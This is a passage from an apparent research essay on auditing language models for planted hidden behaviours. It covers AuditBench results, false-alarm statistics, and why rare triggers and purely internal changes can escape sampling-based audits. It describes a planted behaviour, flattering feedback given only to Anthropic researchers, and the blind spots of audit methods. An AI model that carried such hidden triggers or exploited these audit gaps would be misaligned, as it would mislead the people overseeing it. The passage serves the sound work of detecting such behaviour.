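Unreliable tools made the agent worse. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. The training method mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

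Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, so a successful run could include up to nine wrong guesses. A wrong guess could also describe a real quirk of the original Llama model. A test of an audit should include models with no planted change, trained for just as long on ordinary conversations, and count every false alarm. Suppose an audit detects 80% of hidden changes and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. If 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden change, it raises 135 alarms, of which only 40 are real. Measuring the false alarm rate takes many models without a hidden change. If an audit raises no false alarms on 20 of them, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

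The planted changes should also be made by training similar to the kind under study. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours by supervised fine-tuning, not by optimising a reward. A better test for preference fine-tuning would train models with PPO, GRPO or DPO on a reward or preferences that mix a known hidden component with ordinary objectives. Chen and colleagues did something similar, training models with PPO and GRPO on rewards built from three known objectives.

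### Changes that sampling can't reveal

One AuditBench behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat. For two of the models, the agent found it in 15 and 14 of 16 runs when it could see user messages that the models had written, because many of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic.

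Without such a clue, any audit that relies on sampled prompts can miss a rare trigger, and the trigger usually adds too little to the average KL to show up in the remainder. Diff Mining or activation differences may still detect a trace of it in unrelated text, but only if training left one there.

An internal change may also have no effect on the sampled outputs. If two models give the same next-token probabilities throughout the sampled text, every log-ratio is zero, however much their activations differ. Comparing activations can then show that training changed the model internally, but not whether the change would affect its answers to other prompts or its behaviour after further fine-tuning.
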